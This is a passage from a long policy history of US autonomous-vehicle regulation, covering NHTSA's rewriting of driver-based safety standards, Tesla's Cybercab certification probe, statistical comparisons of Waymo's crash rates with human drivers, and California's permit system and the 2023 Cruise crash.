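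### Rewriting the standards that assume a driver

On April 24, 2025, the Department announced a new framework with three principles: keep current operations safe, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. Rewriting old standards falls under the second principle, and that work drew on NHTSA research into how 81 standards could apply to new vehicle designs.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Advances AV Framework* announced the first three rulemakings in September 2025, and a year later there were eight. Apart from some of the lighting changes, the proposals cover only cars without manual controls.

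| Standard | What would change for cars without manual controls | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 102, transmission | No display of the gear | Proposed March 2026 |
| 103 and 104, windshield | No need for defrosters, wipers or washers | Proposed March 2026 |
| 110, tires | The tire label goes on the left, since there is no "driver's side" | Proposed April 2026 |
| 135, brakes | The same braking performance without a foot pedal | Proposed June 2026 |
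| 108, lights | New equipment rules, including cyan lights | Proposed October 2026 |
| 101, 111, 126, 201 and 208 | Controls and displays, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels | Planned in July 2026 |

The lighting proposal would benefit both Tesla and Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no steering wheel, although Carter (2026) suggests in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that it favors Tesla.

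NHTSA has also removed obsolete text from the standards in 14 final rules on June 3, 2026, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), an overview by the law firm Covington.

The brake proposal matters most because the pedal has been an obstacle since the Google letter. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported the proposal in June. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) quotes NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison as saying the aim was to keep the performance requirements and "get rid of the design-restricting elements".

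None of these changes would regulate how the cars drive. A car without a human driver may not need windshield wipers, but its cameras still have to work in rain, and no federal standard tests whether they do.

### Tesla's Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It did not wait for the brake rule or obtain an exemption. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla had certified that the cars met all "applicable" federal standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day.

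The dispute is over the word "applicable". DaSilva (2026) reported in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* that Tesla maintains the rules on manual controls do not apply to the Cybercab.

On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) describes some of them. The agency asked how a car with no pedal could meet the rule that a foot control must activate the brakes. It also asked about mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla had, removing them afterwards might break a separate ban on disabling required safety equipment. Tesla could face about $139 million in penalties, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to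 sell* (Lambert, 2026).

Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. It replied but marked the whole response confidential, so the public could not see its reasoning. Rivers reported this on November 6, while the investigation was still open.

Tesla has a reasonable argument on policy, since nobody will press a pedal in a Cybercab and NHTSA has itself proposed to drop the requirement for a foot-operated brake control. But its legal argument looks weak, at least on the brakes. NHTSA told Google in 2016 that it could not remove the foot control requirement through interpretation, and the rule it proposed in June would be largely unnecessary if the requirement did not apply. The agency has also said that existing standards stay in force until it finishes changing them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

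Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, called Tesla's decision to ignore the exemption process "gobsmacking" (quoted in Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*). The incentive to skip it is clear, though. Zoox spent about a year on its application and may deploy only 2,500 vehicles a year, while a company that certifies its own car avoids both the wait and the cap.

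In September someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in school zones, and the agency opened a review on October 9, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). Because there is no standard for how the cars drive, the agency has to determine whether the speeding amounts to a safety defect.

### The first standard for driving

On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning specific things a car must be able to do, and an objective test for each. The first formal step is a notice asking the public how to assess the cars. The agency scheduled the notice for October 2026 and was still preparing it in September. A proposed standard would follow, and then a final one.

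Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. This looks optimistic, because the research consortium NHTSA set up in July 2026 to speed the work is due to run for three years.

The United Nations moved faster, and its vehicle regulators adopted a global regulation for automated driving on June 24, 2026, with the United States voting in favor. The regulation covers how a company manages safety, tests its cars, and monitors them on the road. It also requires a safety case, which lets regulators examine the maker's evidence that a car is safe, since they can't stage every situation it might meet.

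This approach is hard to turn into an American safety standard. Two competent reviewers can read the same safety case and disagree, but the law requires a test that gives the same result each time. The vote also does not make the regulation binding on American carmakers, because NHTSA would first have to go through its own rulemaking. One of the 2026 bills would avoid part of the problem by having Congress require safety cases directly.

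### What became of pre-market approval

In 2016 the Department listed approval before sale among the powers Congress might consider giving NHTSA. The 2017 guidance contained no such list. Eno's 2017 report recommended that NHTSA certify automated driving systems, but Congress never gave it that power, and the main bills of 2026 would keep self-certification. Britain chose to approve vehicles instead. Under its 2026 strategy, the Department aims to persuade other countries to recognize the American system.

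The exemption is the closest thing the United States has to a performance check on robotaxis before they expand, because NHTSA can look at how well Zoox's cars are doing before it lets the service grow. But a robotaxi with a conventional design doesn't need an exemption, so this check doesn't apply to it even if it drives badly.

NHTSA expects that once it has finished rewriting the old standards, companies may no longer need individual exemptions. If this happens before there is a standard for driving, a company could deploy any number of pedal-free robotaxis without prior federal review. NHTSA would still have crash reports and recalls, and some states would still require permits. A gap of some years is quite likely because the brake rule is well ahead of the driving standard.

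### Radios for connected cars

Some of the early advice was about a technology that automated cars turned out not to need. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission, which manages the civilian airwaves, set aside a band of radio spectrum so that cars could send each other warnings, for example when one braked hard around a bend. RAND's 2014 guide discussed this spectrum at length, including what would happen if other users shared it. In its 2016 policy, NHTSA also thought that such radios could improve automated driving.

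In late 2016 NHTSA proposed requiring vehicle-to-vehicle radios in new cars. The next administration let the proposal stall. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission opened more than half of the band reserved for vehicle communications to Wi-Fi and similar uses. NHTSA formally withdrew its proposal in 2023.

Robotaxis arrived anyway, without relying on the radios. A radio can only warn a car about other cars that carry one, and the first robotaxis shared the road with millions of cars, cyclists and pedestrians that did not. They therefore needed sensors good enough to work alone, and once they had them the radios became optional. According to Fischer, the Department says in its 2026 strategy that automated vehicles will not depend on connected infrastructure and that it does not expect road owners to invest in such infrastructure for them.

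The advisers reasonably took the radios seriously, since they might have prevented crashes between human drivers. But the subject took up attention that might have gone to other questions, such as who would check the software or what a robotaxi should do when it meets a fire engine.

### Prudence or neglect?

NHTSA's case for waiting to set standards was strong until about 2020. By the end of that year, no company was selling an automated car, and only one had begun a small passenger service without safety drivers. In 2013 the agency had assumed that a licensed driver would sit in front, so a standard from that time would probably have required driver controls. The foot-brake requirement shows how long such a rule can outlast the design it was written for. NHTSA also worried that a standard that measured the wrong thing would give the public false confidence.

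Companies objected even to the voluntary assessment of 2016, partly because it could expose trade secrets. They were more eager to have the old rules removed. Covington notes that the nearly forty comments NHTSA received on outdated standards included complaints that requirements for manual controls may hold back automated vehicles.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of insurers and consumer and safety groups, has long asked for minimum standards as an alternative to either a complete standard or none. These would include a "vision test" to show that a car can detect and respond to the people and objects around it. Minimum standards are a good answer to the objection that driving is open-ended, because crash tests don't cover every crash either, and NHTSA itself accepted in its notice that an obstacle course might provide a baseline.

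Later events strengthened the group's case. By July 2026, Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses (Claims Journal). Anyone listing basic tests in 2020 could have thought of a stopped school bus, which is easy to stage the same way many times.

However, a car can pass a test on a track and still fail on the road, where a bus may be half hidden behind a truck. NHTSA could also use recalls, and a company can fix the software in its whole fleet fairly quickly. So it is hard to say how many of these incidents a basic test would have prevented.

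NHTSA's timetable is harder to defend than its caution. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), the carmakers' trade group, commented on the 2020 notice in April 2021. NHTSA did not announce that it was starting work on a driving standard until March 2026, when robotaxis were already operating in several large cities. It could have spent the nearly five years in between finding out which tests predict crashes on the road.

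NHTSA knew in February 2016 that its foot brake rule blocked cars without pedals, but it took more than ten years to propose a change. Uncertainty about how to measure driving skill cannot explain that delay, because the change only concerned how to test the brakes. Waiting to write a driving standard was prudent until about 2020, but the delay after that, and the whole delay over the foot brake, look more like neglect.

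### Verdicts on the standards advice

In 2013 NHTSA advised against detailed standards because the technology was changing too fast. Its forecast of continued rapid change held up, and so did its advice for the years up to about 2020. NHTSA also predicted that research could support basic requirements by about 2017, but that forecast was wrong.

The federal government followed the advice to wait and set no standard for driving performance. For the years after 2020, nobody can tell whether a basic standard would have prevented crashes or held back better cars, so the advice is untested, including Thierer and Hagemann's view that regulators should hold off indefinitely.

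The 2016 policy correctly forecast that the technology would outpace ordinary rulemaking. It recommended a voluntary safety assessment instead, which remains untested because most companies never filed one. Pre-market approval is also untested in the United States, since Congress never gave NHTSA the power to require it.

RAND's attention to radio spectrum became outdated, at least for automated cars, which reached the public without the radios. The Department no longer plans around the radios.

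## 2016 to 2026: measuring whether the cars are safer than human drivers

RAND advised allowing automated vehicles once they drove better than the average person. NHTSA never wrote a standard for how the software must drive, so RAND's rule was the closest thing to a pass mark. To apply it, an official needed to know the crash rates of both the car and the average driver before the public started riding.

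### How far a fleet must drive to prove itself

RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked in *Driving to Safety* how many miles of test driving it would take to show that a fleet was at least as safe as human drivers. They showed that the cars' safety would be hard to measure.

Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Call that rate F, and suppose a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and its chance of getting through n miles in a row is (1 − F)^n. Once the fleet has gone so far without a death that this chance is only 5 percent, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that its true death rate is below F. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

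n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ F

The approximation on the right works because F is very small. Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the required distance is 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles by themselves.

The 3 in that sum means that the fleet has to drive, without a death, as far as average drivers would go in having about three. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so human drivers reach three of them in far fewer miles. They had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 3.9 million miles, or two months for the same hundred cars. They had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, which lowers it to 1.6 million miles, or one month.

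All of these figures assume a perfect record. By the same method, one death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Measuring a modest improvement also takes much more driving than ruling out a bad car. The last column of the table gives the miles needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting, with 95 percent confidence, that a fleet is 20 percent better than human drivers.

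| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no events at all | Miles needed to show a 20 percent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The human benchmark is uncertain too. The death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that beat the average driver in one decade might not in another. The 2013 average included motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as everyone else. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test. Many people also never report their crashes.

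Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended simulations, staged scenarios and pilot projects, and warned that some uncertainty would remain regardless. They therefore advised regulators to write rules that planned for revision, with evidence collected from pilots, reviewed by a board on a schedule, and used to adjust the safety requirements.

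### The case for releasing the cars early

If nobody can be sure the cars are safer, lawmakers have to choose between allowing them early and waiting. In 2017 Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, modeled how many lives would be lost by waiting for near-perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that releasing the cars when they were only slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

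Kalra and Groves modeled 500 scenarios, varying how the cars were introduced, how quickly people adopted them and how quickly they improved. They compared allowing the cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing them at 10 percent saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years it did so in every combination, according to the passage of their report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

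The case for releasing automated cars early depends heavily on the assumption, explicit in RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, that cars improve faster once they are on the road. As a rough illustration, suppose that 35,000 people die on the roads each year and automated cars do half the driving. Cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers would save 1,750 lives a year, and cars that are 90 percent safer would save 15,750. If early release brings the 90 percent safer cars forward by even a year, the case for it is very strong. If it doesn't change when they arrive, early release still saves lives, but far fewer. If it delays them, for instance because a death turns the public against the technology, one year of delay would cancel nine years of gains from the earlier cars.

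Two crashes each shut down a company's whole program. One was Uber's in Tempe. In the other, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless operations in October 2023. But the backlash did not spread to the whole industry. Waymo's cars drove about 9 million miles without a driver in 2023 and about 40 million in 2024. So far the public seems to have punished companies rather than the technology, which is some evidence for releasing the cars early.

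Nobody has tried the policy that the model supports, because no company has knowingly released a car that was only 10 percent safer than a human driver.

### What Waymo's miles show

Kalra and Paddock were right that a difference in injury rates could be shown sooner than a difference in death rates. In 2024 Waymo's researchers compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving and found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports NHTSA requires companies to file, and calculated the human crash rate from police reports and state mileage data for the same places, road types and vehicle types.

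Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 percent rarer (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent) and crashes that set off an airbag were 91 percent rarer (76 to 98 percent). The researchers sorted the crashes into eleven types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse.

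Waymo keeps a public version of this comparison up to date. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes, 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The 95 percent figure is based on very few crashes, since Waymo's figures imply about three where average drivers would have had about 58. If Waymo was lucky and the long-run number for the same mileage is nearer nine, the reduction would still be about 84 percent.

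Injuries are common enough that 271 million miles is plenty for comparing the cars with human drivers, even though Americans drive three trillion miles each year. The human rate is already known very precisely, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from how many crashes the autonomous fleet has had.

### An outside check

The best independent test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

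The main problem was that companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report crashes to the police, even when they should. So the three researchers read the crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and its company branding. They found that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes might meet that test, including the doubtful cases. They estimated that Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate (60 to 75 percent) and its injury crash rate 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent).

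The judgment about which crashes a reasonable person would report matters a great deal. Federal records for those years contain 372 driverless Waymo crashes on public roads, and counting all of them would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers. After screening, Waymo would have needed about 200 reportable crashes to match the human rate, more than three times as many as the researchers found. They would have had to wrongly exclude more than a hundred crashes to miss that many. Their judgments also agreed well with police involvement, since the police appeared in 16 percent of the crashes they had ruled out and 68 percent of those they were sure should count.

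The results also differed by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco, and slightly above it in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

### Which humans?

Benchmarks for the average human driver can differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is about five times the one IIHS used.

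| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | The same, Waymo | Waymo's reduction, IIHS | Waymo's reduction, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 75% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 78% | 65% |

Part of the gap exists because Waymo raises its figures for human drivers to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report, and IIHS does not. The rest is mostly due to geography. The IIHS figure for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo uses the county and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Those tend to be dense, and dense streets have more crashes. Waymo's choice seems fairer, since its cars were not driving in Oakland in those years.

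In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo reports a smaller reduction than IIHS does, because it counts every alleged injury, however slight, against its own cars. The table therefore doesn't suggest that Waymo chose its benchmark to make itself look better. The two methods' estimates of the improvement differ by 10 to 15 percentage points in each city, but by both methods Waymo is clearly safer than human drivers.

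Matching the roads is a harder problem, and nobody can do it exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's cars spend more time on slow streets, where crashes are milder. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit or time of day in enough detail to correct for this. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that dividing crashes by miles improves on counting them but doesn't by itself make a comparison valid.

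Both comparisons also leave out freeways, where 22 percent of police-reported human crashes in the IIHS data occurred. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The evidence therefore covers only surface streets in a few mostly warm cities. It does not measure how the cars handle the construction zones that led Waymo to suspend its freeway service, or count dangerous driving that causes no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

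Some critics think that the average driver is the wrong comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls it an "unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe", though they defend it as a measure of how people actually drive. In its own testing, Waymo uses a stricter model, a driver who is sober and looking at the hazard, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The nearest substitute comes from insurance data. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over about 25 million miles, bodily injury claims were 92 percent less frequent for Waymo's cars than for all human drivers, and 90 percent less frequent than for people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

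The average driver is the right comparison for the decision RAND had in mind, because robotaxis mostly replace trips by ordinary people in ordinary cars. Eventually, though, the cars should be far safer than the average driver.

### Empty cars

Almost half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 of 64, had nobody inside. An empty car has fewer people to injure, so some of the drop in injury crashes comes from empty cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was hurt in 66 percent of the crashes of human-driven cars it examined and 28 percent of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure was 44 percent when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap.

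This weakens the injury figures but doesn't overturn them. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

Waymo's safety advantage also depends on which miles count. There are hints in the crash data that half of Waymo's miles are empty, though nobody outside the company can confirm this. If so, its police-reportable crash rate per mile with a passenger would be about twice its rate over all miles, and the 68 percent improvement would shrink to 36 percent. This matters when deciding whether a city is better off if people take robotaxis instead of driving themselves, because private cars rarely travel empty. It matters less if robotaxis replace human taxis, which also travel between fares.

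### Who supplies the evidence

Waymo's researchers wrote the peer-reviewed comparisons, and the company supplies the mileage data and writes the crash narratives that outsiders have to interpret. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist of good practice for such studies. Each of these ties might distort the findings to some degree, though none makes them wrong.

Waymo's reported mileage is the least worrying part of the data. The company reported 64 crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had that many reportable crashes in about 16 million miles, so Waymo would have had to report about three times its true mileage to hide a human-level record. Waymo also publishes the data behind its figures, and NHTSA can act against a company that fails to report its crashes.

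The narratives are more of a problem. Jang used a language model to sort thousands of them by crash type, and found that its classifications tended to follow the company's version of events. In 26 cases, the damage locations recorded in the reports indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore used the damage data to determine who hit whom. Even by that measure, automated cars rear-ended another vehicle only about once for every eight times they were rear-ended, whereas among human drivers the two are equal by definition.

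A bigger gap is that no company other than Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Jang could compare the kinds of crashes all the companies have, but not how often they happen. Waymo's record is therefore little evidence of how safe Zoox's or Tesla's cars are. Safety may also differ widely between companies. In the one rough comparison of two companies, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers in San Francisco, while Cruise crashed much more often.

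IIHS wants the government to require every company to report its mileage by month and place. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### Deaths

The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024, but this is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than RAND's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, average drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, and a fleet no safer than they were would have had a one in three chance of having none.

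By June 2026 Waymo had driven more than five times as far, almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. The company still does not report deaths separately, because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. A rough estimate supports its caution. At the IIHS rate, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The difference in fatal crashes would be statistically significant if at most one of those was fatal, but not if two or three were.

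Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one driver at a time with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a company's simulation of its own software is weaker evidence than results from real roads.

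### The 94 percent

The early advisers were confident about the cars largely because of one statistic. Fagnant and Kockelman blamed driver error for more than 90 percent of crashes, and so did Kalra and Paddock. NHTSA's 2016 policy tied 94 percent of crashes to a human choice or error.

The 94 percent figure comes from a survey in which NHTSA sent investigators to several thousand crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash they recorded one "critical reason", usually the last thing that went wrong before the crash became unavoidable, and assigned it to a driver, a vehicle or the surroundings. They assigned it to a driver 94 percent of the time. In its 2015 summary of the survey, NHTSA warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

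Recording only the last failure before a crash hides the earlier ones. An investigator using this method on the Tempe crash could well have recorded only that Vasquez was not watching the road, and the statistic would have left out the failures in Uber's software and staffing. Similarly, if a driver took an unlit, unmarked bend too fast, the investigator would record the speed but not the lack of lighting and markings.

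Software also won't necessarily avoid a crash just because human error led to it. Software never gets drunk, but it can misjudge another car's speed, as people do, and it makes mistakes that people would not. Kalra and Paddock were more careful in their specific figures, which list alcohol, distraction and fatigue as factors in 41, 10 and 2.5 percent of fatal crashes. Those shares overlap, so at most about half of fatal crashes involved failings that software certainly lacks.

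An automated car that made no mistakes would still get hit, so as long as people drive most cars on the road, their errors limit how safe any one automated car can be. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was probably not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes. Waymo's cars were rear-ended at a rate 40 percent below the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher.

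### Verdicts on the average-driver rule

RAND's rule held up as a principle. The cars Waymo released were far from perfect, but on city streets they have injured far fewer people than average drivers would have. The company estimates that they had prevented 841 injury crashes through June 2026. A state that had required proof about deaths before allowing the cars would still not have them.

The rule failed as a working test because nobody could apply it when the decision had to be made. In 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars covered only 74,000 miles there without a driver. Most people would drive that far without a police-reported crash. Miles with a safety driver couldn't make up for the shortage, because the safety driver might have prevented crashes that would have counted. Good evidence on injuries arrived about three years later. The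 rule should have kept Cruise off the road, but the comparison with Uber drivers came out after Cruise had stopped. In 2026, outsiders still can't apply the rule to any company except Waymo. Waymo's record combines all versions of its software, so it can't be used to tell whether the latest version is as safe as earlier ones.

Kalra and Paddock correctly predicted that test driving before release could not show whether the cars were safer than human drivers. They also proposed rules that collect evidence and change on a schedule. The crash reports and Zoox's step-by-step authorization resemble parts of that proposal, but no regulator has adopted all of it, so it remains untested.

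Fagnant and Kockelman assumed that automated cars would crash half as often as others when they made up a tenth of the fleet. That forecast has held up so far for Waymo on city streets and was a little cautious, although the statistic they relied on did not justify their confidence.

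## 2018 to 2026: state permits for cars with no one at the wheel

State officials had to decide whether to allow driverless cars years before anyone could show how the cars compared with human drivers. Arizona and Texas mostly relied on the companies' own assurances about safety. California made companies apply for a series of permits, and in October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

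### Two agencies and five permissions

California's first testing rules required a person on board. New rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took effect on April 2, 2018, two weeks after the Tempe crash, and let companies apply to run cars with nobody inside. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists the main conditions. A company had to state the roads, speeds and weather its cars could handle, keep each car linked to a remote operator, and give the police a plan for dealing with the cars. To serve the public, it also had to certify that the cars could obey all the rules of the road.

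A company that carries passengers needs a second set of permissions from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) explains how the two sets relate.

| Permission | Agency | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Test with a safety driver on board |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Test with nobody on board |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Give driverless rides for free |
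| Deployment | DMV | Offer driverless cars for public use |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Charge for driverless rides |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car can drive safely. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asks how the company will look after its passengers, for example how a rider can reach someone during a trip. If the DMV suspends a company's permit, its CPUC permission lapses automatically. By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, but only six had ever received one to test without a driver, and three had received one to deploy driverless cars.

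Arizona required only a statement, which nobody checked, and Texas's 2017 law did not require an application. Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix in 2020 but could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. California's permit requirements explain part of that delay, and San Francisco's dense streets probably explain some of the rest.

### The vote over San Francisco's objections

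Cruise got its first permission to charge for driverless rides in June 2022. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) limited them to select streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. That December Cruise asked to cover the whole city at all hours.

San Francisco's transportation agencies and its disability office objected. Between May 29 and December 31, 2022, people had called 911 about 92 driverless cars that had stopped unexpectedly, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had also blocked buses and trams, obstructed a fire department vehicle heading to an emergency, and run over a fire hose. The city wanted the CPUC to expand the service in stages, keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at rush hour at first, limit the growth of the fleet, and make the companies publish data on stalled cars.

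CPUC rejected these requests largely on procedural grounds. Its 2020 decision on driverless service had set no minimum level of performance, so its staff ruled that the city was trying to reopen a settled question. CPUC also said it would set no limits on hours, area or fleet size because a car's technical ability was a matter for the DMV. It described the city's incident reports as anecdotes. It also refused Los Angeles's request for cities to have their own permit powers.

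The city had calculated from only about 790,000 miles of driving that Cruise's cars injured people more often than human drivers did. CPUC reasonably objected that this was too few miles, but for the same reason it could not show that the cars were safe. Commissioner John Reynolds conceded this on the day of the vote, according to a CPUC press release (2023), but said he believed in the technology's potential. Thirty-nine groups and individuals had written in support of Cruise, including the National Federation of the Blind and other disability groups.

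On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to approve Cruise's and Waymo's requests to collect fares, and the city filed motions to put the decisions on hold (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023)). Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The DMV's rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit, but it instead got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

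### The crash of October 2, 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market Streets and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

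Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, worked out why the car had moved again. The car's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, but it wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic when it should have made an emergency stop. According to Cruise's published summary, a map error also kept the car from recognizing that it was already in the outermost lane. Luu, a software engineer, adds in notes on the full investigation that the car could have driven as far as 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, which the software registered as a failed sensor.

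The CPUC's August vote was about fares. Cruise could already give free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, so listening to the city and voting no would not by itself have kept the car off Market Street. A cap on the fleet would have made such a crash less likely, because fewer cars would have been out that night.

### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and to answer any questions. The table combines Luu's timeline with two official accounts, the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) and the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

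| Time | Audience | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | The mayor's transportation adviser | The video ran with connection problems, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | The video froze or went black at key moments, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m., but left the dragging out of its written report |
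| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and highway patrol | By the DMV's account, the footage ended when the car first stopped | The DMV received the full video on October 13 |
| 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | Cruise said the car had stopped immediately | CPUC received the full video on October 19 |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transportation, police and fire officials | The full video played properly several times, and officials asked about the dragging | |

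The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead officials in these meetings. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The afternoon meeting with the city supports that finding, because a company that was hiding the dragging would hardly have shown it to the police several times. However, senior executives were preoccupied with proving that the Nissan caused the crash, and early that morning they decided not to correct a press statement that left out the dragging.

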